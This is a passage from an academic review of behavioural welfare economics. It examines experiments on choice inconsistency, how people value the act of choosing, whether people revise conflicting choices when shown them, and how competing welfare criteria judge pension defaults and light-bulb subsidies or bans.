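The share of people who chose the more equal allocation ranged from 32 per cent in the first dictator game to 83 per cent in the last, where the options were $2 each or $2.50 for one person and nothing for the other. People were 39 percentage points more likely to choose an option if they rated it at the top of the scale for overall satisfaction rather than at the bottom. The same difference in ratings made them 31 points more likely to choose it for happiness and 28 for financial satisfaction, but 13 points less likely for guilt and 10 for unfairness. Guilt,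 unfairness and financial satisfaction mattered even among people who gave the same ratings for happiness and overall satisfaction, so neither of those two ratings captures everything people want.

Bernheim and colleagues expressed welfare in dollars by comparing outcomes with cases in which the computer gave the participant some money, gave the partner nothing and mentioned no alternative. An outcome is worth $3 if it is as good for the participant as receiving $3 in that way. On average, participants valued the less equal allocations at $1.03 more when the computer imposed them than when participants chose them (95 per cent confidence interval $0.88 to $1.19). For the more equal allocations, the difference was $0.37 ($0.24 to $0.50). Choosing $4 for oneself was worth $2.68 if the partner could otherwise have had $0.50, and $2.31 if the partner could have had $2.

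Choices in the dictator games therefore overstate how much people benefit from an equal division that someone else imposes. Across all participants' ratings of both allocations, the advantage of the more equal one was $0.80 larger in the dictator games than when a computer chose. A planner who relied on the dictator games would overestimate the number of people better off with the more equal allocation by 7 to more than 15 per cent, depending on the menu.

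When the alternative was $4 for themselves and nothing for the other person, the average participant valued choosing $2 each at $4.34. The more equal allocations were generally worth even more when the computer imposed them, so an imposed equal split seems to have been better for the average participant than an imposed $4. It therefore doesn't follow that most participants secretly wanted someone else to choose the $4 for them.

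The opt-out games allowed the researchers to check the practice of pricing a decision by what people accept to avoid it.

| Dictator game | Value inferred from opting out | Value estimated from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| $2 and $1.50, or $4 and nothing | $3.82 | $3.88 |
| $2 each, or $4 and nothing | $4.11 | $5.01 |
| $2 each, or $3.50 and nothing | $3.87 | $4.77 |

In two of the three games, the usual method undervalued the opportunity to share by about $0.90. People felt worse about taking money to opt out than about receiving the same money from the computer, but the chance to opt out also made the games less pleasant. The more equal allocation was worth $0.42 less, on average, when participants could have avoided the game. This finding is awkward for Sugden's principle that more options are in a person's interest. He could answer that he does not measure interests by feelings, but citizens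 who dislike having certain options might not accept his principle as a rule for their society.

The laboratory stakes were a few dollars, so in March 2025 Bernheim and colleagues surveyed three groups of about 500 people on larger decisions. In one group, 58 per cent mentioned financial decisions when asked which important decisions they avoided thinking about because of negative emotions. The researchers also asked about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from a retirement account from 10 to 30 per cent. Among respondents, 44.0 per cent thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3 per cent thought so if the government imposed it. These answers concern imagined policies, and they go in the opposite direction from the laboratory results, where people preferred to have the same outcome imposed. Economists therefore cannot correct for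 the act of choosing with a standard adjustment in one direction.

Removing mistaken choices from the welfare-relevant domain does not help with any of this, because someone who shares to avoid guilt understands her options. Purifying her preferences does not help either, because a flawless reasoner with the same feelings would also feel guilty and would still be choosing for herself.

The researchers' method depends on two assumptions that a critic could question. The first is that people ultimately want only certain states of mind, including states of mind about other people. Yet someone may share because she thinks her partner should have the money, and feel guilty when she fails to. If a computer gives her all the money, she no longer feels guilty but still has her reason for sharing. The second assumption is that feelings carry the same weight when someone else decides as when people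 choose for themselves. Weights estimated from the opt-out games predicted choices in the dictator games very well, which is encouraging, but participants were choosing in both. When someone else decides, participants make no choices that could be used to check the weights.

### What each method assumes about choice and welfare

The place where an economist draws the line also depends on how closely welfare is supposed to follow choice. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies four axioms that separate the approaches. Behavioural context-independence, the assumption that people choose the same way under every ancillary condition, is a claim about behaviour, and the experiments with mugs and snacks count against it. The other three are values:

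- *Normative individualism*: *x* can be better for a person than *y* only if she would choose *x* over *y* under at least one ancillary condition, and it is better if she would choose it under all of them.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for her is the same under every ancillary condition.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: under each ancillary condition, what is better for her is whatever she would choose under that condition.

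If her choices never depend on the ancillary condition, she can have all three. If she chooses an option over *y* under one condition, she chooses it over *y* under every condition, so by normative individualism it is better for her than *y* under every condition.

Once her choices vary, context-independence and consumer sovereignty contradict each other. Let *d* be the display with the cake at the front and *d*′ the display with the fruit there, and write *x* ≻ *y* for "*x* is better for Joe than *y*". Joe takes the cake under *d* and the fruit under *d*′. By consumer sovereignty,

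cake ≻ fruit under *d*, and fruit ≻ cake under *d*′.

Context-independence means that the ranking under *d* must also hold under *d*′, so the cake would have to be both better and worse than the fruit. An economist who wants to rank them must give up one of the two values.

| Approach | Normative individualism | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Yes | Where choices agree | Where choices agree |
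| Purification | Often not | Yes | No |
| Opportunity criterion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding up pleasure and pain | Not guaranteed | No | No |

P* avoids the contradiction by leaving cake and fruit unranked. Purifiers usually mean to respect individualism but can easily violate it, as they did when they ranked a gamble above the sure $45 that a woman would always choose. Sugden fits the table only loosely, because he follows people's choices without claiming to measure their welfare. The last row refers to a proposal Kahneman once favoured, which was to judge how well a person's life was going by summing her pleasure and pain from moment to moment. Her choices need not agree with the total, and the analyst supplies the rule for adding up.

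The method that Bernheim and colleagues tested can also violate individualism. It might show that someone is better off with the whole prize even if she would share it in every possible setting. Bernheim had earlier refused to draw that kind of conclusion about Norman, who never orders salad. The new method still uses choices, but only to learn how people weigh their feelings.

*Consumer autonomy*, a weaker value than consumer sovereignty, would let economists defer to choice in some of the disputed cases. It adds to individualism the condition that an analyst may treat a person's choice as settling what is better for her only if she knows about every irrelevant feature that influenced her. If a baker puts the best cakes in the window, customers' choices would usually meet this condition, since customers can see what the baker is doing. If a supermarket pumps a scent through the air to change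 shoppers' moods, their choices would not meet it unless they knew about the scent.

Autonomy requires people to accept an influence as well as know about it, because the woman who orders another glass of wine may be well aware of how the restaurant affects her and wish that it didn't. Supporters of this value would have a planner tell people what affects their choices and let them consider a decision in more than one setting, instead of working out what they would have chosen without any influence. This seems a sensible aim for a regulator of advertising. It is less useful for a planner with a mug to allocate, because a student could understand the effect of ownership, accept it, and still give two different prices. The analyst must also have already decided that the scent or the ownership is irrelevant.

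### Whether the analyst's own values come in

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that such decisions always involve a view of what people ought to care about. Economists who infer welfare from behaviour, including those who allow for inconsistent behaviour, claim to need no such view. Kolmar identifies five respects in which behaviour fails to determine welfare. The first four are how possible outcomes are divided into options, what range of things preferences are about, what rule a person chooses by, and how preferences translate into experience. The fifth is that people have no experience of options that are new to them.

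An economist has to fill these gaps to reach any ranking, and Kolmar argues that nobody can do so without a commitment about what counts for welfare. Hence no version of the method can rank options while staying neutral about what is worth wanting. Kolmar concludes that these economists are mistaken in thinking they hold a subjectivist theory, on which a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. Their theory is objectivist in practice, because their working assumptions include claims about her good that do not depend on her attitudes.

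The delegation test supports at least the claim that Bernheim and Rangel's method is not neutral. They recommend it for the practical reason that it lets a planner take guidance from choices, not because of evidence about what matters to people. The method excludes everything about the act of choosing from the option, including guilt, pride and the wish to decide for oneself. The experiment suggests that these can be worth a dollar when only a few dollars are at stake. An analyst who counts them as part of the option will reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

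The stronger conclusion is harder to establish. A director who ignores the position of the cake may only be guessing that Joe doesn't care about it, which is a claim about his attitudes and could be wrong. If he told her that he comes to the cafeteria to try whatever it is featuring that day, she would have reason to treat the featured cake as a different option. His answer would not give her reason to revise a claim about his good that did not depend on his attitudes. Similarly, when a household overpays for electricity, we ignore the layout of the price list because we are confident that the household doesn't care about it, and ignoring it is consistent with almost any theory of welfare.

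An economist can also defer to people without holding a subjectivist theory of welfare. The reasons Thoma (2020) mentions include respect for autonomy and humility about how well anyone else can know what is good for a person. She could then admit to making value judgements and defend them openly without contradicting herself, but she would still need to know which of a person's attitudes to defer to.

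Kolmar's argument is strongest when asking the person doesn't settle the question. Joe may say at the mirror that the display should not influence him, but say at the counter that he likes to take what catches his eye. Someone who shares out of guilt may not know whether she cares about her partner or only about her conscience. If the planner ranks the options anyway, the ranking will depend partly on the planner's own view of what should matter to Joe or the sharer. This happens less often under P* because the planner can leave options unranked, but the planner must still decide what the options are first.

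## Whether people correct their inconsistent choices when shown them

Someone who chooses inconsistently may describe himself differently in different settings, but a researcher can show him both choices together and ask whether he wants to change either. Savage did this with his own answers to Allais's problem and changed one of them. Economists and psychologists have since tried it with many other people, usually using gambles, to find out whether they regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes.

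### What each side should expect

If a woman has a latent preference and one of her two conflicting choices was a mistake, she should change the mistaken one when she sees them together. The order of the choices and the wording of the question should make no difference, because neither affects her latent preference. People who valued a mug as sellers and people who valued it as choosers should settle on similar prices.

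The rival view is that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that this may explain why people's hypothetical choices differ systematically from their real ones, which would be odd if they could look up a stored preference. On this view, some people will see no reason to revise their inconsistent choices, and others will revise them in whichever direction the prompt suggests.

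In practice, whether a person revises her inconsistent choices does not settle whether she has a latent preference. She may refuse because her latent preference itself breaks a textbook axiom, for instance because she hates regret. Someone without a latent preference can still make her choices consistent if she decides that consistency is worth having. A person who revises may have discovered what she wanted, accepted a rule or argument that the researcher has just given her, or tried to please the researcher.

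### Arguments for and against Savage's axiom

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a pair of hypothetical choices like those Allais gave Savage. Those who broke Savage's axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

Twenty-nine people are too few to establish much, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that two much larger studies have since confirmed the result. In one, economists in Osnabrück paid 147 people according to their choices. Sixty people broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards, but many people had switched. Of the 60 who read Savage's side, 32 switched to obeying the axiom, while 31 of the 87 who read Allais's side switched to the pattern he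 defended.

If most people had a latent preference for obeying the axiom, they should have moved mainly towards it. Instead, each argument persuaded some people, which looks more like accepting an argument than discovering a preference. A wish to please could also explain movement in both directions, although most of those who read Allais's argument were not persuaded by it. There is some support for the purifiers' view among people who had broken the axiom in the opposite way to Allais, a pattern nobody has defended. Many of them abandoned it after reading Savage's argument. People seem readier to treat a choice as a mistake when they have no good reason for it.

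### Retirement incomes

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) relied less on persuasion in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They broke the axioms of expected utility theory into steps simple enough to grasp without an argument, and asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary investments that would determine their yearly spending in retirement. The table gives the overall odds for two of these investments, using one of the study's sets of amounts.

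| | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Riskier plan | 25% | 0 | 50% | 25% |

One screen displayed the odds in this form, and another displayed the same plans in two stages. Both plans had a 50 per cent chance of leading to an even gamble between $108,000 and $52,000. Otherwise, the safer plan paid $150,000, and the riskier one led to an even gamble between $225,000 and $108,000. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session, 26.1 per cent had initially made different choices on the two screens.

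The survey then showed students pairs of conflicting answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer, both or neither. Of the pairs they reviewed, the returning students revised 46.0 per cent of those that conflicted and 1.9 per cent of those that already agreed. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, their inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number, compared with 50 per cent for random answers.

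Circular choices fell even further, from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the possible number, but this is weaker evidence. The survey asked students to resolve a circle by ranking the options from first to last, and such a ranking cannot contain a circle. Students could decline to rank the options, so the result mainly shows that most were willing to rank them.

The figure of 1.9 per cent shows that students did not change their answers merely because someone asked about them again. They may still have revised conflicting answers to please the researchers, since only those pairs gave them something to correct. Better evidence against this explanation comes from an axiom that students kept violating. Some screens showed a decision by itself, and others added a greyed-out picture of what might have happened earlier but had not. Inconsistencies between the two versions showed no sign of falling in either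 session, though students who only wanted to please would presumably have removed them too. Benjamin and colleagues connect this exception with regret, which a reminder of what might have been could easily provoke.

It is harder to tell whether people who revise their choices have discovered a mistake or formed a new preference. In the later part of the study, the researchers asked students who made their choices consistent why they had done so. The possible answers included "I made a mistake when I first chose" and "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". The researchers count both as accepting the axiom, although the second describes a new preference rather than a corrected mistake. The difference matters less for their purpose, because they follow Hausman in holding that economists can usefully attribute error-free preferences to people without supposing that these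 exist. They propose to treat the reconsidered choices as the welfare-relevant domain. That remains an assumption, since the fact that people changed their answers cannot show that the second answers should count over the first.

The revisions also did not make the students noticeably more or less cautious overall. This would be expected if many of the original conflicts were slips of attention that went either way. The mug case is different because ownership pushes people's valuations in one direction.

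### Choosing rules as well as lotteries

People may change their choices out of embarrassment if a researcher explains a rule only after they have broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked people about the rules first. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw diagrams of six standard rules, or axioms, in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose themselves, knowing that real money might depend on the answer. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose *A* over *B* and *B* over *C*, you choose *C* over *A*". About 85 per cent accepted the standard rules, and about 10 per cent accepted the opposites.

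Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. One of the rules, the condition that Erna broke, was that a choice should stay the same when rejected options are removed. Someone breaks it if she picks a 20 per cent chance of $10 when the other two options are a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but picks the chance of $6 when the chance of $7 is removed. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their lottery choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way.

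| Rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Removing rejected options changes nothing | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| No circular choices | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence, which Allais's pattern breaks | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Better odds are always better | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| All six opposite rules | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

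A general wish to please does not easily explain why participants accepted so few of the opposite rules and dropped them so much more often. It is harder to rule out that they accepted the standard rules because they had just been shown them, since they had first seen those rules earlier in the same hour. Accepting a rule also did not help participants follow it. They broke accepted rules 30 per cent of the time and declined rules 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

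We also cannot tell from the table which lottery people preferred. The woman in the example could make her choices consistent by taking the chance of $10 both times or the chance of $6 both times. Nielsen and Rehbeck count either change as correcting a mistake, though the two imply opposite rankings. They chose their questions to provoke violations, and say the experiment was not designed to show how revised choices differ from the originals.

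An online repeat of the exercise with 500 people used only the independence rule and its opposite. For each rule, people resolved 31 per cent of conflicts by changing their lottery choices to fit it. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36 against 17 per cent), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This gives some reason to doubt that careful reasoning leads people back to independence. One participant, who had switched all the inconsistent choices to what the rule would pick, wrote that they were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and so seems to have used the rule to settle hard choices.

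Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, giving people more equal weight and allowing for each person having made many choices. People changed their lotteries to fit a standard rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, the one against circular choices and the one about rejected options. The comparison is weak for at least one other rule, which requires people to make the same choice each time, because only seven conflicts involved its opposite. People corrected 79 per cent of their violations of the rule itself.

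In March 2025 the same researchers tested the rule about rejected options on 451 people in the United States. The rule was accepted by 78 per cent and its opposite by 51 per cent, so at least 29 per cent accepted both. People who broke the rule after accepting it changed their lottery choices to follow it in 21 per cent of cases on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The tendency to correct violations of this rule therefore seems real, but it was much smaller than in Ohio, and most conflicts did not end in a correction.

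Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules. They also interpret persistent violations of independence as a sign that people reject that rule. These explanations have different implications for latent preferences, because someone who didn't understand that her choices conflicted might have corrected them if she had. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

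### A design that gives people reasons to break the rules

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. Including absurd opposites of the standard rules may have made those rules look attractive, and people who declined a rule had no chance to show that they had broken it on purpose. In their own experiment in Bonn, Herweg and colleagues left out the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". They let every participant review all the choices relevant to a rule at once, whether or not those choices conflicted with it.

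They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a random number determines which column applies.

| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 only 38 per cent, so Lottery 1 has better odds overall. Yet in some draws, someone who chose Lottery 1 would get nothing and know that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who fears that regret might sensibly choose Lottery 2.

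The main analysis covers 237 people and four rules. In about a quarter of cases, a person broke a rule and then clearly accepted or rejected it. People accepted the rule and corrected their lottery choices in 30 per cent of these cases, and rejected it and kept breaking it in the other 70 per cent. They were more evenly divided on the rule that better odds are always better, with 41 correcting their choices and 34 persisting.

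These proportions depend heavily on which cases are included. When Herweg and colleagues kept only the cases in which people had accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13 per cent for the rule about better odds. The wider count is also biased, because it classes a violation as intentional when someone declined the rule, broke it and then changed nothing. That person may have been tired, or may have declined the rule only because they like to choose for themselves. In about 29 per cent of the cases classed as intentional, however, people had changed their minds about the rule, so they had not simply left everything unchanged.

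Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, which didn't show which prizes went together. None of them chose a lottery with worse odds. In the main experiment, where people could see which numbers paid what, 52 per cent did so at least once, and 34 people kept such a choice when they could revise it. The chance to revise therefore did not remove the effect of the display. Each group reviewed its choices in the format it had already seen, so nobody had to reconcile choices made in different formats. A purifier could say that the plain list made the better lottery obvious, while someone who thinks regret is a reasonable concern could say that it left out information people cared about.

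### Seeing no error in either choice

People who refuse to revise their choices may not think they made a mistake. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, calls it an "error error" to assume that one of two conflicting choices must be a mistake. In his view, the setting can change how much an outcome is worth to someone. For example, a cake at the front of the counter may seem fresher, and a guaranteed prize brings security that a nearly certain one does not.

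The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed people whose preferences between two bets reversed depending on whether they were choosing or pricing. They chose a bet with a high chance of a modest win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Lichtenstein explained to them what they had done, and most did not want to change their answers.

A wish to please the interviewer cannot easily explain these refusals, though it could explain the opposite response. Oliver makes this point about smokers who say on reflection that they want to quit. He is less convincing when he infers from the consistent direction of the reversals that people intend them. People also consistently overestimate distances in fog, without intending to. Oliver accepts that some people may understand choosing better than pricing, and that reversals have become less common in some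 experiments after people received financial feedback.

Oliver's argument can hold even if people have quite definite values in each setting and do not construct their preferences on the spot. But it counts against the purifier's claim that a single ranking lies behind both choices. Where he is right, a researcher who presses people to reconcile their answers may replace two accurate reports with an inaccurate one.

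### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment that measures only whether people's choices become consistent cannot show that they have recovered a latent preference. Experiments should also test whether people who start from opposite choices end up with the same ranking.

Researchers could randomly assign people to value the mug first as sellers or first as choosers. Each person would then value it in the other role, see both figures, and decide whether to replace them with one. Suppose the two groups' medians start at $7.12 and $3.12 and settle at $6 and $4 after people reconsider. Each person might now be consistent, but the gap between the groups would have shrunk only from $4 to $2, leaving half the effect of the starting role. If people had latent prices and reflection revealed them, the gap should close almost completely.

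The researchers would also need to vary the prompt. They could give some people a case for the seller's figure, some a case for the chooser's, some both and some neither. If the final prices followed whichever argument people had read, persuasion would explain them better than the discovery of a true preference. Keeping both figures should take as much effort as changing them, because tired people may otherwise keep them to avoid the work. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last.

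A different researcher should then ask everyone again some weeks later, without reminding them of their earlier answers. This would make people less likely to answer to please the researcher or to repeat a figure they remember. Benjamin and colleagues' second session partly did this, but about four in five of the returning students could expect to see different sums of money, which makes it hard to compare their final rankings directly.

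If the groups converged, it might be because people constructed similar answers by reasoning in similar ways, rather than because they had a latent price. The difference would matter little to a planner, who mainly needs an answer that does not depend on where people started. If the groups stayed apart at $6 and $4, people might have no latent price, or they might still be influenced by their first figure. In either case, a planner who trusted only the reconsidered valuations would have a narrower range than before.

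## The same policies judged by each method

Planners can rarely show people their conflicting choices and ask them to reconsider. An employer that runs a pension scheme usually knows only how many workers joined under each set of rules it has tried, and must choose between the rules on that evidence.

### A pension with two defaults

Suppose that 40 per cent of a firm's new workers enrol in its pension when they have to fill in a form to join. The firm then changes the default, enrolling new workers unless they fill in a form to leave, and 85 per cent stay in. No worker has faced both rules, so the firm has never seen anyone choose inconsistently. But if the workers hired under each rule are alike, and nobody chooses an option only when it is not the default, the firm can work out how many would. Anyone who fills in a form to join would also have stayed in if enrolled automatically, so 40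 per cent enrol under either rule. Anyone who fills in a form to leave would not have filled one in to join, so 15 per cent stay out under either rule. The remaining 45 per cent would choose inconsistently, because they follow whichever default they face.

P* ranks enrolment above non-enrolment for the 40 per cent and below it for the 15 per cent. It does not rank the two for the 45 per cent, who sometimes choose one and sometimes the other when both are available. The firm therefore cannot use P* to show that automatic enrolment makes these workers better or worse off. Under P*, compulsory enrolment would make the 15 per cent unambiguously worse off, because they would always leave if they could.

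A purifier would set the default to suit the latent preferences of the 45 per cent, but Sugden denies that these workers must have such preferences. By his standard the two defaults are nearly equivalent, because any worker can switch out of either one by filling in a form. He has a reason to object to compulsory enrolment because it removes the option of staying out of the pension, even if few workers had ever used it.

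### Extending the answer to people who follow the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the workers who choose the same way under both defaults and assume that these workers choose what they prefer. In the example, the share of them who prefer enrolment is

40 ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 73%.

This figure is a minimum if some workers defy the default, leaving when the firm enrols them and joining when it does not. Suppose that 10 in every 100 workers do this. They are among both the 40 who fill in a form to join and the 15 who fill one in to leave. That leaves 30 workers who always enrol and 5 who never do, so 86 per cent of the consistent workers (30 of 35) prefer enrolment.

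The 73 per cent is also higher than the average of the two enrolment rates, which is 62.5 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that the difference could decide a referendum in which support depends on the wording of the question. If half the voters saw each wording and support matched the two enrolment rates, the proposal would get 62.5 per cent of the vote and miss a two-thirds majority, even though 73 per cent of the voters unaffected by the wording supported it.

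The share of the whole workforce who prefer enrolment could be anything from 40 per cent, if none of those who follow the default prefer it, to 85 per cent, if all of them do. For a majority of the workforce to prefer enrolment, more than 10 of every 45 followers would have to prefer it. To get a single figure, an economist has to assume something about how the followers differ from everyone else. If people follow defaults because they are busy or inexperienced, followers may want much the same as other workers of their age and income. If people follow defaults when little is at stake, the followers are the workers with the weakest preferences, and the share of them who prefer enrolment may be quite different from the share among other workers.

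Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in its 401(k), a workplace pension, in April 1998. The firm added 50 cents for each dollar a worker contributed, up to 6 per cent of salary, and it enrolled new workers at 3 per cent unless they chose otherwise. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under the old default and 85.9 per cent under the new one. By the same reasoning as before, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred enrolment. The table shows the results for the other employees under different assumptions.

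| Assumption about those who follow the default | Share of followers who prefer enrolment | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49 to 86% |
| They are no keener on enrolment than consistent employees | 0 to 78% | 49 to 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
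| They have less at stake than similar employees who are consistent | 56% | 69% |

The third assumption looks doubtful, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred enrolment. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were much more likely to prefer enrolment.

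Changing the default mainly affects the people who follow it, so the middle column matters more to the firm than the last. Each of the three assumptions that yield a single figure implies that most followers would rather be enrolled, so a purifier who went by majority preference would choose automatic enrolment under any of them. But that agreement comes entirely from the assumptions, since the data alone are compatible with no follower preferring enrolment. Goldin and Reck say that their analysis should stop at the consistent employees if the others have no preferences that matter. On Sugden's view it does stop there, and the 78 per cent describes only the consistent employees.

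The consistent employees may also be making a mistake. Someone who stays out of the pension under both defaults may be giving too much weight to money today (present bias), and a method that accounts only for the effect of the default would count this as a preference. Goldin and Reck found evidence that makes present bias less plausible as the whole explanation, though it cannot exclude it. Employees who left within two years lost the firm's contributions, and the groups that seemed least keen on the pension were the least likely to be at the firm two years later. Young, low-paid staff who expected to move on had a good reason to prefer the cash. If some of those who stayed out would have joined when asked a year ahead, adding that choice to the domain would remove the P* ranking for them too.

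A further experiment could replace part of the assumption with evidence. Goldin and Reck suggest changing something that affects how easily people follow a default but not what they want, for instance by giving a random group of employees a simpler form. Suppose that in the first example the simpler form raises enrolment from 40 to 50 per cent under the old default and lowers it from 85 to 80 per cent under the new one. Then 15 per cent of workers have stopped following the default, and two-thirds of them enrol. The firm would still not know what the 30 per cent who follow the default with either form want. Sugden could add that the experiment shows what people choose when given a simple form, not necessarily what they wanted all along, though this hardly matters to a firm that can adopt the simple form.

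### What it costs to opt out

Counting workers ignores how much each one gains or loses, and the effort of departing from the default. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) address both in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* by modelling how defaults influence pension contributions, using realistic numbers. They consider four explanations: the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and a tendency to treat the default rate as a reference point. The best default depends on which explanation is right, which choices the planner counts, and whether the firm penalises people who make no choice. They still find reasonably robust arguments for setting the default either at the highest contribution rate that the employer matches or at zero.

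An invented example shows how the explanation can matter so much. Of ten new workers, six would each be $300 better off in the pension and four would each be $300 worse off. All ten behave as if filling in a form cost them $400, so they accept whatever default the firm sets. Compared with leaving everyone out, automatic enrolment produces a net gain of $600. The firm could instead threaten a fine large enough to make everyone return a form choosing whether to join. The six would then join and the four would stay out, for a net gain of $1,800 minus the cost of filling in ten forms.

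If each form really costs a worker $400 in time and worry, requiring a choice leaves the ten workers $2,200 worse off in total than if the firm had enrolled none of them. If they were only putting off the form, and it costs each of them $10, requiring a choice leaves them $1,700 better off in total. A planner should enrol everyone automatically in the first case and make everyone choose in the second.

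Their choices may support both figures. Suppose that a week earlier each worker would have paid no more than $10 to have someone else deal with the form. An analyst who keeps both choices in the domain gets a range from −$2,200 to $1,700. The $600 from automatic enrolment lies inside that range, so this analyst cannot recommend either policy over the other. A purifier who regards procrastination as an error would use the $1,700 figure and recommend making everyone choose.

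The example treats the form as part of the option, so a worker who stays out to avoid the form has not rejected the pension itself, and the $300 figures still hold. If the default instead changed how attractive the pension seemed, those figures would also be in doubt, and the analyst would again have no P* ranking of the options for the 45 per cent.

### Light bulbs

Pension records show what people chose but not what they understood. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) gave people information and measured how their choices changed, to find out whether governments should subsidise compact fluorescent bulbs or ban traditional incandescent ones on the ground that shoppers ignore running costs. LED bulbs were still rare then.

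Their main experiment used 1,533 members of a nationally representative American online panel. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at up to 15 pairs of prices. A treatment group then read and heard that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including the bulbs and the electricity, and had to answer a question about the difference. A control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then chose again, and one decision, picked at random, determined what they received.

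The information increased what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. At equal prices, it raised the fluorescent bulb's share of choices by 12 percentage points, to about 77 per cent, so nearly a quarter of informed people still preferred the incandescents.

Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the informed choices show what people truly want. Buyers who would switch to the fluorescent bulb for a $1 subsidy valued it at about $0.50 less than the incandescents before they received the information. The information raised the valuations of people like them by $2.11, so switching makes them $1.61 better off. Because they make up 12.6 per cent of the market, the gain is $0.20 per package sold. Larger subsidies attract people who prefer incandescents more strongly, and beyond $3 the losses exceed the gains. A ban also forces people to switch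 even if they would refuse the fluorescent bulb at any price on offer.

The table compares two policies, first by people's original choices and then by their informed choices. The figures are in dollars per package sold. The figures for the original choices use the same data but omit the correction for misinformation.

| Policy | Judged by original choices | Judged by informed choices |
|---|---|---|
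| $3 subsidy | −0.21 | +0.26 |
| Ban on incandescents | −1.07 | −0.44 |

In a footnote, Allcott and Taubinsky restate their method in Bernheim and Rangel's terms: the uninformed choices are suspect, and the analyst deletes them where they differ from the informed ones. An analyst who wasn't convinced that the uninformed choices were mistakes would keep both. The ban would still be a loss at either end of the resulting range, but the subsidy could be a loss or a gain. The true ranges would be somewhat wider than the table suggests, because its figures are averages and the information lowered some people's valuations. Deleting the uninformed choices therefore determines whether the subsidy is judged a gain or a loss, but seems to change only the size of the loss from the ban.

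The evidence for deleting the uninformed choices is fairly good. People's estimates of the savings from fluorescent bulbs varied widely, and the information narrowed the spread, which suggests that many had misjudged the running costs. The information had about the same effect on those in the treatment group who also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and warm up slowly, so it is less likely that people were trying to please researchers who seemed to favour one bulb. Allcott and Taubinsky still say that perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach is its assumption that information only removes errors.

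Much of the case against the ban depends on the 4.3 per cent of buyers who refused the fluorescent bulb even when it was free and the incandescents cost $10. Their choices imply that they valued the incandescents at least $10 more but don't reveal the exact amount, so Allcott and Taubinsky assume $15, based on what such buyers said when asked. Without this group the ban would be slightly beneficial, but if the group is included at $10, the ban would still cause a loss of about $0.22 per package.

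A different model of error could reverse the verdict on the ban. Even after learning about the $40 saving, an unusually large number of people valued the two packages within a few dollars of each other. Some may have had a good reason, such as expecting to break or discard the bulb early. Others may have given too little weight to a saving spread over many electricity bills, a bias that information would not correct. In a rough calculation based on the second explanation, Allcott and Taubinsky find that the ban produces a gain of $1.22 per package and that the best subsidy rises to $8. A purifier who accepted that model would support the ban. Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, that conclusion would require evidence that these informed buyers had misunderstood something.

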